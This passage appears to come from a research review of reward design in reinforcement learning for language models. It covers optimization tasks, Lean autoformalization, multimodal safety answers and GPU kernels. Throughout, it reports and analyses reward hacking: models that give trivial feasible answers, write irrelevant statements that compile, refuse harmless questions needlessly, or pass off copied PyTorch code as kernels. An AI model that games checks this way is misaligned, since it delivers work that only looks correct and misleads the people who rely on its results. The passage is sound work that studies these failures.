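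A program that gave the eight trivial answers and failed the other two tasks entirely would have an overall SR of 83%. That is well above GPT-4o's and nearly three times Qwen2.5-7B's, so these models clearly don't fall back on trivial answers whenever a problem is hard. On the selection tasks, GPT-4o could have reached 67% by taking every subset in set cover and six items in each knapsack, but it reached 14.7%. It usually found no valid solution on these tasks, although Li and colleagues write that models like GPT-4o "often settle for the first valid solution they find".

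Bisection fits the premise much better. Nine models, including GPT-4o and o3, gave valid splits on 96% to 100% of the problems, and all nine had a QR between 48% and 56%. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which gave valid splits on only 67%, had a quality of 51% among those splits. Such similar scores from different models suggest that many of them split the network more or less arbitrarily. An arbitrary split of 50 vertices separates about 51% of all pairs, so it would score around 50% if the solver's split cut about a quarter of the link weight. Scoring a random split would test this explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking had a QR of 77.1%, so a language model can find better splits.

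The models that nearly always gave valid splits had this weakness without any training on a flat reward for the task. They would also have learned almost nothing from such a reward.

### Seven problems without task training

*Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose and reasoning models on seven problems, five of which are not in *Forge*'s set. The table gives the share of feasible answers, followed by the optimality gap, or how much worse the feasible answers were on average than a specialist solver's.

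| Problem | A simple way to a feasible answer | GPT-4o | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | Keep the listed order | 39% / 34% | 91% / 306% | 48% / 71% |
| Orienteering (collect the most reward within a distance limit) | Make one short trip | 59% / 55% | 8% / 44% | 60% / 41% |
| Vehicle routing with limited loads | Serve one customer per trip | 15% / 77% | 50% / 139% | 26% / 30% |
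| Maximum independent set | Choose one vertex | 8% / 12% | 66% / 9% | 41% / 2% |
| Minimum vertex cover (the fewest vertices that touch every link) | Choose every vertex | 6% / 17% | 33% / 3% | 38% / 4% |
| Flow-shop scheduling (every job visits the machines in the same order) | Keep the listed order of jobs | 88% / 21% | 98% / 17% | 100% / 17% |
| Job-shop scheduling (each job has its own order of machines) | Run one operation at a time | 7% / 98% | 20% / 78% | 5% / 26% |

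Jiang and colleagues attribute the high scores on flow-shop problems to the answer being just an ordering of a few job numbers. A tour is also an ordering, but only 39% of GPT-4o's tours were feasible. Length probably explains much of the difference, since the flow-shop problems they tested had at most 20 jobs, while the tours had up to 100 cities. A model with a 1% chance of error on each item would list 10 jobs correctly about 90% of the time, but 90 cities only about 40% of the time.

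On independent sets and vertex covers, the models' infeasible answers seem to have come from trying to find good solutions. GPT-4o's feasible independent sets were only 12% smaller than the solver's on average, so they cannot have been single vertices. DeepSeek-R1's were within 2%. A model that tries to find the largest set and overlooks one link gives an infeasible answer, whereas a single vertex is always feasible. A feasibility-only reward encourages the opposite behaviour, so training on it could change the model considerably.

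The tours from o3-mini look much more like the shortcut. They were feasible 91% of the time, and their average gap was 306%, which means they were about four times as long as the solver's. Visiting 50 cities scattered over a square in random order gives a tour about 4.6 times as long as the best one. The average gap is therefore in the range that copying would produce, though it doesn't prove that o3-mini copied lists.

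Jiang and colleagues also tested a method in which DeepSeek-V3 wrote and ran search programs. Its solutions were feasible for 84% to 98% of the problems of each type, compared with 5% to 73% when the same model answered directly. Feasibility is therefore much easier to achieve when the model can use code.

### When there may be no valid answer

Li and colleagues build each problem around a known solution, so a feasible answer always exists. In *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), about half of the problems have no feasible answer, and a model can reply that a problem is impossible.

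One task was to colour a network with only three colours. GPT-5.2 correctly labelled 99.8% of the impossible problems, but it also labelled most of the solvable ones impossible and produced a valid colouring for 4.4% of the solvable ones. With extended reasoning, that figure rose to 24.3%. Without extended reasoning, the model's accuracy in telling solvable from impossible problems was 50.4%, compared with about 47% for always answering "impossible". On larger problems, GPT-5.2 often wrote fewer tokens and gave up sooner.

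A reward that treats a correct "impossible" like a valid colouring would therefore create another trivial answer, since always answering "impossible" would earn nearly half the maximum reward on these problems. Answers would also be harder to check. A program can verify a colouring by looking at each link once, but there is no known check of similar speed that no colouring exists, so the designer would need a solver to label the problems in advance.

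Wang and colleagues also asked models to colour graphs with as few colours as possible. Giving every vertex its own colour is always valid, but GPT-5.2 produced a valid colouring on only 22.2% of these problems.

### Newer models

Scores from 2026 are higher but still imperfect. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 200 business problems to answer without a solver. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, gave feasible answers to 65.0% of them. Average feasibility was 85.0% for choosing which facilities to open but 0.8% for assigning crews, where coverage, workload and qualification rules interact.

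Feasible answers were usually good, averaging between 89% and 96% of the optimum depending on the model. Tso and colleagues conclude that feasibility is the main bottleneck, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that feasibility is easy. But the high quality may partly reflect the problems, because tight enough constraints rule out most poor answers. In facility location, where feasible answers were common, none came within 0.1% of the optimum. The median gap was 9.4%, a real loss but far smaller than that of a single-vertex independent set.

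Some failures had little to do with search. In bin packing, most violations came from putting items into bins that weren't in the prompt. In project planning, models kept giving tasks less time than the prompt required. A model rewarded for valid answers could probably learn to avoid such errors quickly, even without getting better at optimization.

*SCHEDBench* (2026), a benchmark of six families of scheduling problems, gives a clearer example of feasible but very poor answers. In one setting, GPT-5.5 gave feasible answers to 61.5% of problems overall, but its rate ranged from 4.8% to 98.0% across families. GPT-5.4 gave feasible answers to only 8.5%, and nearly all of them came from one family, in which models as different as GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar rates of 64% and 70%. The median gap of GPT-5.4's feasible answers was 434%, so a typical one had an objective value more than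 five times that of the best schedule, where lower is better. In another setting, GPT-5.4 gave feasible answers to 39.6% of problems, and its median gap was only 3.2%. How well a model appears to schedule can therefore depend on the setting and on which problems it answers feasibly.

A problem's size and details matter as well as its type. *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World* (2026) reports that strong models do well on small problems, but as problems grow, their solutions are less often feasible and lower in quality, even when the models reason for longer. *OPT-Engine* (2026) found that adding simple constraints to textbook problems cut accuracy sharply, whereas rewording them or changing the objective made little difference. It attributes this to models relying on patterns from familiar versions of the problems. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models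 on constraint problems with adjustable difficulty, and GPT-5.5's accuracy was 87.6% on the easier set and 66.9% on the harder one.

Tasks presented as pictures show a similar spread. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Flash gave feasible answers to every partition problem but to only 30.5% of the constraint problems. Its partitions had a QR of 95.8%, so easy feasibility doesn't have to mean poor quality. But on path problems, o4-mini had an SR of 49.5% and a QR of 19.3%, so its feasible answers were only 39% as good as the solver's.

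Writing code helps, but it doesn't make every problem easy. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large optimization problems, 99% of Claude Fable 5's programs ran, but only 69% of its answers were feasible. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) compared hard problems with closely related easy ones, both rewritten to remove familiar wording. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs passed every test on 68.4% of the hard problems and 94.4% of the easy ones. On colouring problems, it scored 52.4% with three colours and 100% with two, where a simple alternating rule is enough. The strongest models now available are newer and probably do better.

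### How training changes the picture

Qwen2.5-7B starts with an SR of only 4% on FORGE-Bench tours, but that can be enough for it to start learning from a reward for valid answers. At that rate, 48% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one valid tour, and GRPO strongly reinforces these rare successes.

The model also starts on easier problems. Li and colleagues sized their easy training problems so that baseline models would succeed on 70% to 90% of them. Their easy tours have 10 to 20 cities, compared with 45 to 55 in the benchmark. The model could therefore find feasible solutions easily at the start of training even though it fails nearly all of the benchmark's tours.

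By the end of training, feasible answers were no longer rare. In runs that trained only on tours, the model's SR on the benchmark rose from 4% to at least 97%. After training on all ten tasks, its SR on the selection group was 93.7%. This implies an SR of at least 81% on subset sum, which has no trivial answer.

The premise is therefore most convincing as a claim about what models can learn. For tours, a trivial answer exists and training makes valid answers routine, but the untrained 7B model seldom gives one at benchmark size. Bisection is easy from the start for most models, while subset sum becomes manageable only with training or a stronger model. The final scores don't show how many training steps these improvements took, so they are weaker evidence that feasibility is easy early in training.

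## Experiments that change only the reward

Researchers can measure a reward's effect by training one model several times on the same problems and changing only the reward. Li and colleagues did this with their ten tasks, and the claim about early reward hacking comes from their discussion of the results. The final scores fit the claim fairly well, but they don't show how or when the model reached them.

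### How Li and colleagues trained their model

Li and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an open model with seven billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO on 15,000 problems. They split the training into three stages of 5,000 problems, each going from easy to medium to hard. They repeated this cycle so that the model would not forget the basics while training on larger problems.

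The reward has two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{feasibility}}$$

The format part is +1 if the answer has the required layout and −1 if it doesn't. The feasibility part is −1.5 for an infeasible answer. For a feasible answer, it is the ratio between the model's objective value and the heuristic solver's, as in QR. In the five-city example, if the layout is correct, a 44 km tour earns 1 + 1 = 2, the 80 km tour earns 1 + 0.55 = 1.55, and a route that leaves out D earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

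*NP-ENGINE* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the project with the same ten tasks and the same reward. Its trained model has exactly the same scores as the one in *Forge* on every group of tasks, so the two papers almost certainly report on one model. However, their descriptions of its training differ, as *NP-ENGINE* mentions 5,000 examples and three passes through the data, while *Forge* describes fresh problems in each stage.

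### Three rewards compared

Li and colleagues also trained the model with two simpler rewards. The binary reward checks only feasibility and gives every feasible answer 1.0. The coarse reward doesn't use the solver's solution as a reference. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on worked solutions with supervised learning, which uses no reward. Li and colleagues don't report the last column below, which is QR divided by SR. All figures are percentages.

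| Training | SR | QR | Quality among feasible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 14.6 | 49 |
| Binary reward | 86.6 | 17.8 | 21 |
| Coarse reward | 76.2 | 25.6 | 34 |
| Quality-aware reward | 93.1 | 46.6 | 50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8 | 43.0 | 76 |

The abstract of *Forge* reports a 28.8% improvement over binary rewards, meaning 28.8 percentage points. The QR is 46.6% with the quality-aware reward and 17.8% with the binary reward, a ratio of 2.6.

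Training on the binary reward nearly tripled the share of problems with a valid answer, but the average quality of valid answers fell from about half the solver's to about a fifth. This is the best numerical evidence that a feasibility-only reward leads to poor valid answers.

Whether it counts as reward hacking depends on which models are compared. QR, which counts invalid answers as 0, rose slightly, from 14.6% to 17.8%. If QR stands for the true reward, both the proxy and the true reward went up, so the change from the untrained model to the trained one is not a hack under Skalse and colleagues' definition. If QR had peaked early in training and then fallen, the change from that peak to the final model would be a hack, but we can't tell from the final scores whether this happened.

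### Did the answers really get worse?

The drop from 49% to 21% could in principle come from a change in which problems the model answers validly. Before training, its valid answers had an average quality of 28% on the graph tasks, 29% on planning, 50% on scheduling, 51% on bisection and 57% on subset selection, so more valid answers on the graph and planning tasks would lower the overall average.

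But this effect is too small to explain the QR of 17.8%. If quality in each group had stayed at the untrained level, an SR of 86.6% would have given a QR of at least 35%, however the valid answers were spread over the groups. Quality must therefore have fallen within at least one group, though part of that fall could come from shifts within a group, from one task to another or from easier problems to harder ones.

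Bisection helps estimate how poor the binary-trained model's other answers were. Valid splits from the untrained model and most other models score about 50% on average. Suppose the binary-trained model's valid splits were about as good, and that it gave them on between 67% of the problems (the untrained model's rate) and all of them. Its valid answers in the other four groups would then have averaged only 12% to 15%. That is within the 5% to 25% range estimated earlier for trivial answers, such as a single vertex or a separate colour for each vertex.

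So the binary-trained model's scores are about what a model would get if it gave mostly trivial answers. But this inference depends on an assumption about bisection, and reading a few dozen of the answers would be a much better test.

### Where the quality-aware reward helped

Li and colleagues report results by group for the untrained model, the model trained on the quality-aware reward and the fine-tuned model. Each cell below shows SR and then quality among feasible answers, in percent.

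| Task group | Untrained | Quality-aware reward | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 11.0 / 28 | 89.7 / 31 | 35.0 / 84 |
| Scheduling | 40.0 / 50 | 85.0 / 51 | 63.0 / 91 |
| Bisection | 67.0 / 51 | 99.0 / 54 | 96.0 / 52 |
| Selection | 26.7 / 57 | 93.7 / 84 | 68.0 / 91 |
| Planning | 3.5 / 29 | 98.2 / 29 | 22.0 / 76 |

Only subset selection showed a large gain in quality. On planning, the model went from almost never giving a valid answer to almost always giving one, but its valid answers stayed at 29% of the solver's quality. Overall, training multiplied QR by 3.2 and SR by 3.1, so nearly all of the gain in QR came from giving valid answers more often.

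The rise in overall quality from 49% to 50% slightly understates the improvement under the quality-aware reward, because training added most of its valid answers in the groups where quality was lowest. If quality in each group had stayed the same, the overall figure would have fallen to 43%. The improvement was therefore about 7 points, three quarters of which came from subset selection.

The planning scores imply that the Hamiltonian cycle task must also accept cycles that skip some vertices. If only a cycle through every vertex counted, every valid answer would be at least as good as the solver's. The model gave a valid cycle on at least 96% of the problems, so its QR on planning would have been at least 48%, but it was 28.9%. Three vertices that all link to one another are therefore a trivial answer to this task too. The trained model's valid cycles had at most 60% of the solver's length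 on average, even though it earned more for longer cycles throughout its training.

A quality-aware reward therefore does not guarantee that valid answers will be good. The experiment shows only that the binary reward made valid answers much worse, while the quality-aware reward left their quality mostly unchanged.

Supervised fine-tuning gave the opposite result, with fewer valid answers but much better ones. Li and colleagues generated 10,000 solutions with a larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and fine-tuned the smaller model only on those with at least half the solver's quality. On scheduling, its QR was 57.2%, against 43.5% for the model trained on the quality-aware reward. But it produced fewer valid schedules, so some of this advantage may come from answering only the easier problems validly. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's average on five tests of logic, mathematics, science and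 instruction following from 50.4 to 38.4, whereas training on the quality-aware reward raised it to 53.6.

Model size may matter too. When Li and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the quality-aware reward, the quality of its feasible answers rose from 49% to 62%. They don't report training this model on the binary reward.

### Weak points of the comparison

Each reward seems to have had only one training run. The benchmark's 1,000 problems keep the sampling error in SR to about one percentage point, but a second run with a different random seed could have given a very different result.

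Other runs in the same table give some idea of the spread. Li and colleagues trained the model on the quality-aware reward with three algorithms (GRPO and the related GPG and GSPO), each with and without the ordering from easy to hard. Quality among feasible answers ranged from 37% to 50% across these six runs. The binary run's 21% is well below all of them, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain it. The lowest figures came from GPG, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes that run as tending to settle for feasible answers far from the best.

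The same six runs undermine another conclusion by Li and colleagues, that feedback on quality also strengthens a model's grasp of the constraints. They base it on a higher SR with the quality-aware reward (93.1%) than with the binary one (86.6%), but the binary run had a higher SR than four of the six quality-aware runs. The choice of algorithm and the order of the problems seem to matter at least as much as the reward.

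The training schedule could also have affected the main comparison. Repeating the easy-to-hard cycle instead of going through it once raised SR from about 73% to 93% and QR by 15 points. The table indicates that the binary run used the easy-to-hard ordering, but not whether it repeated the cycle. If it didn't, the schedule might account for about half of the 28.8-point difference. The schedule would less easily explain the low quality of the valid answers, since a single pass with the quality-aware reward still gave about 43%.

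The rewards are also underspecified. Li and colleagues don't say whether the binary run kept the format reward or the penalty of −1.5. They say only that the coarse reward lacks the reference solution. Without one, a program could, for example, rank a group's tours by length or give every valid tour the same reward. The second option would make the coarse reward a feasibility-only reward too.

A more worrying problem is that the binary-trained model's scores on four of the five tests outside optimization (43.4, 73.0, 30.5 and 78.3) are the same as those Li and colleagues report in *NP-Engine* for a model trained on tours alone with the coarse reward. That model's QR on tours, 25.6%, is also the coarse run's QR on all ten tasks in *Forge*. Two separate runs could easily tie on one test, but so many ties suggest that someone may have copied or relabelled results between the tables. The binary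 run's SR and QR may still be correct, but repeating the experiment would be more valuable than analysing these figures further.

Even if every number is right, the comparison supports only part of the claim. Li and colleagues don't count hacked answers, and they give no group results or training curve for the binary run, so they provide no data to support the statement that hacking starts early.

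### The same comparison on tours alone

The quality-aware reward looks less effective in the experiments on the travelling salesman problem. In *NP-Engine*, Li and colleagues trained the model on this problem alone, once with the coarse reward and six times with the full one. The six runs differed in their mix of easy, medium and hard problems and in whether the easy ones came first.

With the coarse reward, SR was 90.0% and QR was 25.6%. With the full reward, SR was between 97% and 100% and QR was between 26.9% and 29.0%. Quality among feasible answers was therefore 28% or 29% in every run. Comparing each tour with the solver's seems to have made valid tours slightly more common but not shorter.

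The untrained model produced only four valid tours, with an average quality of 48%. Four tours are too few to conclude that training made the model worse at planning routes.

All seven runs agree suspiciously closely. The trained models may have learned only to list every city once. The generator draws each distance at random from a fixed range, so the cities have no layout for a model to exploit, and the listed order is on average no better or worse than a random one. The actual range is unknown, but suppose for illustration that the distances run from 10 to 100 and the solver's tours average about 15 per link. A random order would average 55 per link and score 15/55 ≈ 27%. Li and colleagues could test this explanation by scoring the listed order on their 100 test tours.

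If that is what happened, the model took the shortcut even though shorter tours were rewarded all along. This is consistent with the toy calculations on common and rare answers if the model seldom samples better tours.

### Other experiments that compare rewards

In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of a graded reward on another optimization problem, with three random seeds for each. The task resembles the knapsack problem, except that pairs of items can raise or lower each other's value, some items require others, and some exclude each other. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, writes a program that searches for a good selection. Most of the reward depends on the selection's value, and that part is zero if the selection breaks any constraint.

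With the full reward, 97.8% of the answers were feasible, and their value was on average 5.0% below that of the best solution found by any tested method. The full reward included a small penalty for programs that sort items by weight and ignore the interactions between them, along with a bonus for code that mentions relevant concepts. When Massoudi and colleagues removed the penalty and the bonus, feasibility fell to 74.8% and the average gap rose to 34.7%.

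They attribute the fall to the model's habit of writing greedy programs, which pick the item that looks best at each step and never revise earlier choices. The reward for quality still had the largest weight, but the model went back to the easy method, much as it may have done with tours.

In another variant, Massoudi and colleagues added a reward that compared each answer with a known good solution, roughly as *Forge* does. Feasibility fell to 65.3%, and the gap among feasible answers rose to 40.6%. They suggest that the added signal varied so much that the model learned to take risks on high-scoring but invalid selections. In *Forge*, however, the reward with a reference solution did better than the one without, so neither result supports a general rule.

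Another experiment deducted a fixed amount for each constraint an answer broke, instead of setting the score to zero. Feasibility fell to 57.4%, and the average gap rose to 43.5%. Almost all of that gap comes from the 42.6% of answers that were infeasible, each of which counts as a gap of 100%, so the valid answers were still good.

Even the scale of a graded reward can affect results. When Massoudi and colleagues changed only the estimate of how much value the interactions could add, which sets the scale, feasibility fell from 97.8% to 70.4% and the standard deviation between the three seeds rose from 0.2 to 24 points. If a small change to a reward can make results vary this much, single runs such as those in *Forge* should be read with caution. None of these variants used a flat reward, so they don't test a feasibility-only reward.

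A smaller difference appears in *From Search to Signal* (2026), in which a language model designs heuristics for tours and an evolutionary search builds on the ones it admits. The full method gives admitted heuristics different weights, and the binary version gives them all a weight of 1. Over seven seeds, the weighted reward led to tours that were 0.387% shorter on average, with shorter tours in six of the seven pairs. Results on tours had already influenced the design of the weighted reward, so the comparison favours it somewhat. The binary reward may have done well because admission to the search presumably depends on quality, which would make it a much better signal than validity alone.

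*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) studied question answering, which is not an optimization task. It replaced an exact-match reward with one graded by overlap with the correct answer, and changed nothing else. The average score was 48.2 with the graded reward and 48.0 with the binary one. An exact match already identifies the best answer, so grading adds little, which helps explain why binary rewards sometimes work well. A feasibility check, by contrast, gives the same reward to the best tour and to a valid tour several times as long.

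A binary reward can also be too strict. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 answers earned any reward under a pass-or-fail scheme, and even answers that met about 90% of the criteria got zero. If the successes were spread evenly, about 98% of the groups of six would have contained no success and so provided no learning signal. A binary reward for tours could have the same problem if it required them to match the solver's length exactly. The threshold for full reward therefore matters as much as the reward being binary, and a feasibility-only reward sets that threshold as low as possible.

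The model's starting point matters too. Jiang and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7B model on 500,000 solver solutions for each of their seven problems, then trained it using GRPO with a reward for both satisfying constraints and solution quality. After fine-tuning alone, the model often broke a constraint slightly to get a better objective value. On orienteering problems, reinforcement learning raised the share of feasible answers from 54% to 92%, while the average gap from the solver's solutions widened from 2.3% to 4.3%.

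Jiang and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the extra problems the model now solved. This is plausible, because if the original 54% kept their average gap of 2.3%, the newly feasible 38% had an average gap of about 7%, which is still good for a route. They didn't train a version without the credit for quality, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the fine-tuning. But a model that has already learned to give good answers should be less likely to fall back on trivial ones, and Li and colleagues' model had no such preparation before reinforcement learning.

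## Reports from other fields where validity earned the reward

In other fields, a verifier may check whether an answer has the right format, a program gives the right output or a mathematical statement compiles, rather than whether a solution meets a problem's constraints. Low-effort answers can pass each of these checks, and researchers in several fields report that their models learned to give such answers.

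Most of this evidence consists of case reports, in which a team training a model for some practical purpose noticed a problem and described it. These reports show that the failure happens and what form it takes, but not how common it is, because a team that saw nothing odd has little reason to write about it. They also rarely separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the model, the data and the algorithm. The most useful reports compare training with and without one part of the reward.

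### Formal statements that compile

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Someone first has to translate the theorem from ordinary language into Lean, a step called autoformalization. Lean's compiler accepts a statement if the word "sorry" replaces the proof. The compiler checks that the statement is well formed, but can't check whether it means the same as the original theorem.

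*FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained models for this task using GRPO. The reward was 1 if the statement compiled and a second language model judged it consistent with the original, and 0 otherwise. Without the consistency check, the model quickly learned to write the same irrelevant statement for every problem. The paper's example is a theorem that asserts "False", with "sorry" for a proof. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, 100% of this model's statements compiled and none were consistent with the original.

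This result is much more extreme than the one in *Forge*, because "False" has nothing to do with the problem, while a copied list of cities is still a solution to the right problem, though a poor one.

The failure arose because honest attempts were unreliable, not because few valid answers were good. On another set of advanced problems, one of the untrained models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, wrote statements that compiled only 3.7% of the time, but about two thirds of those that compiled were also consistent. At that rate, always writing "False" would earn the compile-only reward about 27 times as often as an honest attempt. The team also trained without a KL penalty, which would have pulled the model back towards its original behaviour.

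Removing the compile check instead led the model to a different shortcut. It copied ordinary language from the problem into its response, so 75% of its answers passed the consistency check but only 0.3% compiled. With both checks, 35.6% of the main model's statements on ProofNet compiled, and 26.2% passed both.

A model could also learn to fool the judge. Huang, Jin and colleagues checked for this by reviewing samples by hand. The judge accepted 50.4% of their trained model's compiled statements, while the human reviewers accepted 38.8%. For an older system that had not trained on their reward, the figures were 37.4% and 25.0%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 points too high in both cases, so training doesn't seem to have made the model better at fooling it. However, this judge was smaller than the one that supplied the reward, and the model could have learned to exploit weaknesses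 specific to the larger one.

*Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) reports a milder result for a model that can call checking tools while it writes. With only a syntax check, 75.7% of its statements on the ProverBench benchmark were consistent with the original, and adding a consistency check raised this to 89.8%. The comparison removed a tool rather than part of the reward, so it doesn't contradict *FormaRL*. It suggests that a compile check is harmless as a source of feedback but dangerous as the whole reward.

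### Answers in the right format

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that answer questions about images. In one experiment with charts, the reward checked only the format of the answer. The reward rose by a factor of 4.7, while accuracy rose by a factor of 1.1.

These factors exaggerate the contrast. Accuracy that starts at 60% cannot double, but a reward that starts near zero can grow many times over. The paper also reports reward efficiency, the gain in accuracy per unit of reward gained. It was 0.172 for the format-only reward and between 0.724 and 0.769 for rewards that depended on the answer's content. However, this measure depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward would halve the efficiency but leave GRPO's updates unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

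Accuracy did not fall, so by that measure training with the format-only reward was mostly wasted. But a large judge model scored the answers lower after reinforcement learning than before, which suggests that the training did some harm.

The main experiments concern safety. The model sees an image and a question and must answer if the question is harmless and refuse if it is risky. The simplest reward checks only whether the response contains a refusal phrase. On a harmless question, any answer earns 1.5 and a refusal earns −1.5. On a risky one, a refusal earns 3 and an answer earns −3. Apart from small adjustments for length and repetition, a useless answer to a harmless question earns as much as a good one.

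This reward also favours a policy that ignores the image. In the main training set, 234 of the 649 questions are risky. Before the small adjustments, always refusing would earn an average of +0.12 and always answering would earn −0.12. A model that can't tell risky questions from the rest therefore earns the most by refusing everything.

Yao and colleagues define the reward hacking rate (RHR) as the share of the trained model's answers that the judge classifies as hacking, such as needless refusals and generic replies. The table gives the RHR, in percent, for four model sizes on questions that are clearly harmless or clearly risky.

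| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal check only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Plus words shared with a reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Plus names of objects in the image | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Credit for matching a reference answer helped at every size. Further credit for naming objects, added along with a penalty for unsupported words, was meant to make the model look at the image, but a response can earn it by mentioning the objects without using them. With this addition, hacking rose slightly at all four sizes. Each increase is small for a test of 320 questions, but chance is a less likely explanation because hacking rose every time.

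On charts, the team replaced word matching with a judge that compared the response with the image, and RHR fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They used the same judge model in training and evaluation, so part of the improvement may come from learning what that judge scores highly.

The table also shows that the hacking rate depends on the model as well as the reward. The refusal check led to more than twice as much hacking in the smallest model as in the largest. The rate also depends on the algorithm. In a stress test that gave the highest reward for one exact refusal phrase, RHR was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others.

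### Counting failures that the reward favours

RHR includes bad habits that a model had before reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues therefore introduce the newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR), which covers only the questions on which the trained model's answer earns more than the earlier model's answer:

$$\mathrm{NRFR} = P(\text{new answer is a hack} \mid r_{\text{new}} > r_{\text{old}}).$$

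If 40 of the new answers on a 100-question test are hacks, RHR is 40%. If the reward rose on 50 of those questions and 25 of the new answers to them are hacks, NRFR is 50%. Yao and colleagues found NRFR above RHR in several settings, including with models of 2 and 32 billion parameters. They advise developers to monitor NRFR during training and treat a value above RHR as a sign that training is creating failures.

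That conclusion goes a little too far. NRFR above RHR means that hacks are more common where the reward rose than overall, not that the hacks are new. Under the refusal check, each word lowers the reward by 0.01, so a model that already refused a harmless question can raise its reward just by refusing in fewer words. The shorter refusal would count towards NRFR even though the failure is old. New failures could be measured directly by counting the questions on which the old answer was acceptable and the new one is a hack.

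The paper's side-by-side scores are better evidence of harm. With the refusal check, the judge scored the smallest model's answers an average of 0.98 points lower after reinforcement learning than before, on a scale from 0 to 10. The largest model's answers dropped by an average of 0.64 points, and 54.9% of them got worse.

NRFR would be easy to compute for tours, because a program can measure their length without a judge. A developer could count a valid tour as a hack if it is, say, more than twice as long as the solver's. But a feasibility-only reward rises only when an invalid route becomes valid, so NRFR, like Skalse and colleagues' formal definition, misses valid tours that get longer. RHR would catch these tours if the threshold for a hack were low enough, so NRFR should supplement RHR, not replace it.

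### GPU code that gives the right output

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs an operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Several teams have trained models to write kernels that do the same work as given code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, but faster. This task resembles route planning more than the other cases do, because a program can check whether the output is correct and then measure the speed. The model can take a shortcut by calling PyTorch's existing operations instead of writing its own kernel.

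*AutoTriton* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if it passed the tests and contained a kernel in the language Triton, and 0 otherwise, regardless of its speed. The paper reports results on five test sets with 600 tasks in all. The totals below are calculated from its percentages.

| Kernels | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 143 | 185 |
| Correct and faster than the reference code | 53 | 74 |
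| Correct and more than twice as fast | 23 | 22 |

The flat reward increased the number of correct kernels and of modest speed-ups, but not of large ones. On one set of 100 tasks, correct kernels rose from 27 to 45, while those more than twice as fast fell from 3 to 0. The share of correct kernels that beat the reference went from 37% to 40%, so there was no general collapse in quality like the one in *Forge*.

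However, many of these correct answers were not the Triton code the team wanted. The check for Triton code looked for a label that marks a kernel. Without this check in the reward, 25 of 100 answers on one test set and 18 of 166 on another lacked the label. With it, 6 and 5 answers lacked the label, compared with 4 on each set before reinforcement learning. Only the reward differed between the two cases, so this is good evidence that rewarding correct output alone encourages plain PyTorch code.

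The check also allowed other shortcuts. Some responses used Triton for an easy step and PyTorch for the computationally heavy one. Others contained a Triton kernel that the program never called. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest rewarding speed as a possible remedy.

*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) retested the AutoTriton model with a stricter check, which rejects kernels that leave the core work to PyTorch. The model had ten attempts per task. The share of tasks with at least one correct answer fell from 87% to 57% on single operations and from 94% to 1% on short sequences of operations.

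The reward can't be the only cause. On the sequences, Qwen3-8B fell from 56% to 0% and DeepSeek-R1 from 79% to 14%, though neither was trained specifically for kernels. KernelLLM, which was trained on examples without reinforcement learning, wrote more fake kernels for single operations than its base model did.

Estimates of how often reward hacking happens also depend heavily on the check used to detect it. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found hacking in about 10% of the AutoTriton model's answers on single operations. They checked whether any Triton kernel actually ran, so a kernel that did only a trivial part of the work passed.

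### Cheap kernels when speed is rewarded

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, rewarded speed from the start and still found models copying the PyTorch code. A correct kernel in their project earned

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}},$$

where *T* is the running time, and an incorrect one earned 0. A copy of the reference runs at the same speed as the reference, so it earns 1.3. A genuine kernel that runs at half that speed earns 0.8. A model that can barely write a working kernel therefore does better by copying, even though the reward takes quality into account.

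In early experiments, a seven-billion-parameter model often copied the reference or wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues blame a mismatch between the model's ability and the tasks' difficulty. When every genuine attempt fails, the copies are the only answers with a positive reward, so GRPO strongly reinforces them.

The team switched to a model with 32 billion parameters, which reduced the problem but didn't end it. The new model wrote kernels for simple steps and left computationally heavy ones, such as convolutions, in PyTorch. The team then gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

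They also gave partial credit for code that compiled or ran, and the model produced kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. In another test, when they raised the bonus for correctness from 0.3 to 1, the model concentrated on correct kernels and explored speed less, and its reward levelled off. But the reward also levelled off when they removed the bonus, so a plateau alone is weak evidence about which part of a reward is at fault.

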